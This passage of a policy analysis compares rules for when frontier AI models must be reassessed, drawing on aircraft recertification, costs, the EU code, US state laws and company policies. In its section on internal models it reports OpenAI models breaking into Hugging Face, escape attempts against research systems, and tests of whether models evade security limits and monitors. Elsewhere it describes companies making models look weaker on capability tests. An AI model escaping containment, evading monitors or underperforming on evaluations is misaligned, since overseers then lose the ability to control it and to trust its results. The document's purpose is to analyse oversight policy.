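Reuse was only one cause. The FAA did not know enough about MCAS, had too few experienced engineers and delegated much of the approval work to Boeing. The reviewers also heard of signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did that work.

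In the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), a group of six aviation authorities proposed comparing each new version of a product with the originally certified design and considering it together with all earlier relevant changes. This resembles comparing an AI model with the last one its developer fully tested. A change would automatically count as significant if it invalidated the assumptions behind the original approval. After weighing the costs and benefits, the research organization MITRE advised against a simpler remedy, a fixed date after which nobody could amend an old certificate.

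Careful reuse can also be very slow. In August 2026, the FAA (2026) approved another version of the plane, the MAX-7, after almost a decade of review. An AI developer that replaces its model every ten weeks can't spend that long reviewing each one.

Aircraft engineers can identify parts that a change doesn't affect, but AI developers usually can't do this for a model, because further training can alter behavior that has no obvious connection to the training's purpose. Developers therefore have less reason to assume that an old result still holds, but they can rerun most automated tests on the whole model within days. Human trials and the search for new jailbreaks take longer, so developers will most want to reuse those results.

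## Rules that decide when safety work must be repeated

Developers can't always choose how much old evidence to reuse. Laws, voluntary codes and a company's own policies may require a new assessment for each model, after a certain rise in capability, or on fixed dates. If a developer releases twice as many models, a rule that applies to each model doubles the required work, while a rule with fixed dates adds none. Most current rules require at least some work for each release, but they give developers a lot of discretion over what counts as a new model and how thoroughly to test it.

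### One developer under different rules

Suppose a developer releases six models a year and raises its effective compute 16-fold each year. (Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted upward for better methods.) Each model then has about 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before.

The developer could double its releases to 12 a year by dividing the same yearly progress into smaller steps, or by keeping each step as large as before, which would raise effective compute 256-fold in a year. The table shows how many full assessments each rule would require per year.

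| When the developer must do a full assessment | 6 releases | 12 smaller steps | 12 full-size steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| For every new model | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| When effective compute is four times that of the last fully assessed model | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Every six months | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Every year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At each training start and each internal deployment | 12 | 24 | 24 |

The last row assumes one training run and one internal deployment per released model. Models that never reach customers would add to it.

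At the cost sheet's middle estimate of $22.9 million per assessment, fully assessing every model would cost $137 million a year for six releases and $275 million for 12. Under the fourfold rule, with a $4.4 million check on each model that isn't fully assessed, six releases would cost $63 million. Twelve would cost $90 million if the steps between models got smaller and $127 million if they didn't. Two assessments a year would cost $46 million however many models the developer released.

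A law could instead require outside evaluators to work inside the company all year. Six evaluators provide 72 person-months a year. Unless the team grows, going from six models a year to 12 leaves the developer's bill unchanged but cuts the time for each model from 12 person-months to six.

The fourfold rule best matches safety work to progress, since it requires more assessments only when models improve faster. But effective compute is hard to measure, and a model can gain a dangerous ability from better tools or specialized training without a fourfold rise in effective compute. A calendar rule is much easier to enforce, though it takes no account of how much the models have changed.

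### Laws and the EU code

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs must report on each model to the AI Office. According to passages METR quotes, it must also complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. It must repeat the assessment if it has reason to believe its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it chooses, such as a set date or amount of training compute.

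The six-month requirement may rarely affect a company that replaces its models quickly. GPT-5, for example, was still on sale at the six-month mark but may no longer have been among OpenAI's most capable models.

The code requires less work on a model that is similarly safe to one the developer has already assessed. For example, the developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators for such a model, but it must first run quick benchmarks to show that the model is no more capable in the relevant area. Each new model is compared with one that was assessed, so small improvements shouldn't add up unnoticed from model to model.

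Under the code's guideline, most evaluations should get at least 20 business days. miclchen found the same figure in AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard, which says assessing "substantially novel systems" often takes at least that long.

Testers can spend the 20 days on snapshots while the developer finishes the model, so they don't have to delay the launch. But at 12 releases a year, launches are only about 21 business days apart. A team that spent 20 on each model would have almost no time for anything else, so the developer would need more teams or would have to show that many of its models were similar to earlier ones.

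California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also ties its main report to releases. A large developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Separately, the developer must send the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models.

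SB 53 sets when a developer must report but leaves the amount of testing up to the developer. Each developer writes its own safety framework and must follow it, so a company that promises less has less to do. A developer can meet the requirement on outside evaluators by reporting that it used none. California is still working out how to apply the law, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that the state's choices will affect AI governance across the US and abroad.

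New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) says that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that New York, like California, also requires system cards for frontier models. A developer that already writes a card for each release probably has little to add.

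Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If releases speed up, each developer will still need only one audit a year, though the auditor may have to look at more models. An audit probably costs much less than testing a flagship model (see the cost sheet).

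### What companies have promised

The nine company policies in METR's December 2025 comparison that cover the timing of evaluations use very different triggers.

| Developer | When it tests or assesses a model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2, since replaced) | Full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements |
| OpenAI | Every frontier model it plans to release, and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains |
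| Google DeepMind | First release of a new frontier model, and later versions with meaningful new abilities |
| Meta | First tests on an early snapshot, with deeper ones if it performs well enough |
| Microsoft | A first check at least every six months, with deeper tests for models that show frontier abilities |
| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold |
| Amazon | During training, before release, and before major updates that could add abilities |
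| G42 | First tests throughout a model's life, with deeper ones if they can't rule out danger |
| Magic | Full tests once a model passes 50% on a coding benchmark |

Only Naver, Microsoft and Anthropic's old policy set a maximum number of months between assessments. Naver's rule comes closest to depending only on the calendar, so doubling its releases might not add any assessments. Under OpenAI's rule, doubling releases would double the work if every release counted as a frontier model.

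Google DeepMind promises to keep assessing later versions of a model only until it retires the model or deploys a more capable one. When models are replaced faster, that promise ends sooner, even if customers go on using the old model.

OpenAI's second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers its legal duties in the EU and California and uses the laws' compute thresholds to identify the models they cover. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, the one in the table, doesn't depend on those thresholds, so a model could fall outside a law's definition and still require tests under OpenAI's own policy.

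Anthropic now ties some safety work to each model release and some to the calendar. In February 2026, it said it would keep publishing a system card with each release and expected to publish a broader risk report every three to six months. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes rules for choosing outside reviewers of those reports and giving them access. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the policy also introduced a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments.

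A periodic review can reveal faults in how a company runs its systems. The August 2026 report disclosed that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testing a new model before launch probably wouldn't have revealed this operational fault.

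The same report shows how a calendar rule can miss a model. Anthropic published it on August 14, covering the period up to July 15. If the next report came six months later, in February 2027, Fable 5.1's entire time as the newest Fable model, from September 1 to November 9, would fall between the two reports. The model's system card filled that gap, so periodic reports work better as an addition to per-model tests than as a replacement.

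Periodic reports can still have the problem of relying on evidence from earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as one of four arguments that severe, hidden misalignment was very unlikely in the models it covered, though it also drew on alignment tests of the covered models themselves.

### Models that customers never see

Rules triggered by a release can miss models that a developer uses only internally. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. A law that required tests only before a sale would not have covered that model.

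OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's path from training to customers into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment training to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access and continually has its strongest models try to break out of the research systems. The risk rises sharply when employees start using a model for ordinary work, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code.

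Before deploying a model internally, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security limits and whether monitors can follow what it is doing. Some tests replay records of real programming work to see how the new model would behave. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, publishes a system card, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. It also reviews alerts from the period of internal use, which give it evidence that the earlier tests could not provide.

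Each released model goes through two reviews, so doubling releases from six to 12 would raise the number of reviews from 12 to 24. The work might not quite double, because the second review can use evidence from the first.

A model that stays in research doesn't reach either review, but OpenAI's September proposal for safety documentation during training would cover it. OpenAI would like this documentation to amount to a full safety case but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

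### Amodei's proposals for federal law

In his November essay, Amodei calls for a federal law that would use several of these triggers together. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei bases the law on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of frontier development.

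Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describes a rule that would require companies to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or began using one internally. The rule would have covered OpenAI's research model. But there is no model to test when training starts, so the developer has to base its assessment on earlier models, smaller training runs and the safeguards it plans to use. The rule would therefore add assessments but might not add much new evidence about each model.

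Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would also have to test frontier models, and the government could block any release or internal training that posed an unacceptable risk. Mandatory testing would address Lawrence Chan's complaint that testers depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine. It wouldn't give testers enough time unless the law or the agency set a minimum.

Embedded evaluators would work inside the company permanently. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place among a bank's staff (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026). They would check whether the company followed its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine training methods as well as finished models.

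Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may become reluctant to criticize it, and they may hope to get a job there. OpenAI's rules for its own pilot cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and the publication of findings. These should help, but a company that can end the arrangement still has power over its evaluators. A law requiring their presence would remove much of that power.

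### Waiting periods

Amodei's speed limit would make companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. He suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Parekh says safety and security staff may use the new model during those two weeks. They therefore get a head start over the people working on capabilities.

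The proposed wait is long compared with current release schedules. Fable 5.2 came out 69 days after Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 had triggered a 90-day wait from launch, Anthropic's capabilities researchers would still have been barred from using it when Fable 5.2 came out. In practice, the wait would probably slow releases, and minor updates might not count as significantly more capable. Anthropic's 14 days would take up about a fifth of the 69 days between the two releases.

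A company can sell the model from the first day of a waiting period, so the wait costs far less revenue than holding back a finished product. It also doesn't stop the company from launching before outsiders have finished their tests. The safety benefit comes later, if slower research leaves more time between models.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that a 60-to-90-day rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The second delay is longer, presumably because the wait would slow one improvement after another. The 14-day version would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

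These are medians of very wide ranges. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so the real delay could be much shorter.

The same group estimates from its modeling that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Even so, the delay seems to do less to slow overall progress than a 14-day wait that Anthropic applied to every new frontier model.

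Lifland supports Amodei's first three principles and wants a longer wait. One of his two broader objections is that a few months won't be enough. The AI Futures Project thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. That is far longer than the US lead over China, so the US would probably need an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

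The other objection is to Amodei's fifth principle, which would block a model above a certain level of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research. Computing power is presumably easier to measure than safety, and Lifland expects bitter disputes over whether a model is safe enough because the science of risk assessment is still weak. A cap would also apply all year, however many models a company released. But it would only slow development, and someone would still have to decide which models were safe to sell.

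### What a legal minimum changes

A common minimum for testing removes the advantage a company can gain by testing less than its rivals. Suppose each week of delay costs $35 million in revenue, and one developer tests its finished model for four weeks while its rival tests for one. The careful developer gives up $105 million more than its rival on each release. If a law requires both to test for four weeks, they give up the same amount.

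If the careful developer thinks a model needs six weeks of testing, however, the last two weeks still cost it $70 million that its rival doesn't have to pay. A minimum protects companies from pressure to test less than the law requires, but not from pressure to do no more. It may even give them an excuse to stop at the minimum, since they can tell customers they have met the legal standard.

The EU code partly deals with this by requiring at least "state-of-the-art" methods for bringing out a model's full abilities. When one developer or tester finds a better method, the others eventually have to match it. But the standard rises only if someone invests in better methods, and it gives less guidance on how long a company should keep looking for faults.

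Liability can give companies a reason to do more than the legal minimum. Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that a company that obeys AI laws should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees but doubts that lawsuits are enough without regulation, because a company's incentives still don't match the public's.

Stricter states could also raise the minimum over time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. Developers would then have to follow several sets of rules with different triggers. They could probably use the same test results for most sets, so the extra cost would be mainly paperwork.

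### Ways around the triggers

Per-model rules give a company a financial reason to call a new model an update. By the cost sheet's estimates, a light check costs $18.5 million less than a full assessment. If the full assessment would also have delayed the launch by four weeks, the company could avoid losing another $140 million in revenue.

A model's name is a poor guide to how much has changed since the previous version. GPT-5.2, for example, apparently had a new architecture. California's rules partly address this by covering substantially modified versions of old models, but the developer first decides what counts as substantial. A regulator could check that decision with a short set of tests on every release, much as the EU code does for similarly safe models.

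Per-model rules can also lead companies to save up improvements for fewer, larger releases. That would give testers more time with each model, although they would have more changes to examine. Customers would wait longer for improvements, including safety fixes unless the rule exempted them.

A capability trigger gives a company a reason to make its model look weaker. The company could put little effort into finding the best prompts and tools, or stop testing once the score was comfortably below the limit. Outside testers can catch this only if they have enough access and computing power to find out for themselves what the model can do at its best.

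Companies can get around calendar rules by timing their launches. A model released the day after a report's cutoff date may not appear in a report for six months. Even if nobody does this deliberately, infrequent checks miss many models. If an annual audit falls on a random date, a model that is its developer's newest for 69 days has a 19% chance of being the newest on that date. The chance is 38% with a check every six months and 76% with one every three months.

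An annual auditor can still read a model's records after the model has been replaced, and most models stay on sale for at least a year. If a company skips a test in March, the auditor may find out in December, too late to protect the model's first users. But the prospect of being caught may deter the company from skipping the test.

### Small developers

Fixed duties take the largest share of revenue at companies that earn little. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, two full assessments a year at $22.9 million each would take 9% of revenue, six would take 27%, and 12 would take 55%. For Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate of revenue, 12 would take about 0.4%.

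California and New York therefore reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The small developer in the earlier examples, which earned $10 million a month, would fall well below that limit. But a company that passes the limit takes on all the extra duties at once, and full assessments would still use up a large part of its income at that point. The state laws don't require tests as expensive as those in the cost sheet, so the actual increase in cost may be much smaller.

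Revenue is also a rough measure of danger. A well-funded startup could train a very capable model before it had many customers, and a developer that gives its models away might never earn $500 million. Amodei's test of whether a company is at or near the frontier would cover such developers, but they would need investors to pay for the assessments.

Under G42's policy, if one of its models scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another organization's model that is definitely below a danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. A small developer behind the frontier could use the same rule to avoid paying for another expensive trial. The larger company whose model is used for comparison would have to publish enough about its tests for others to rely on them, and the small developer would still have to test its own safeguards.
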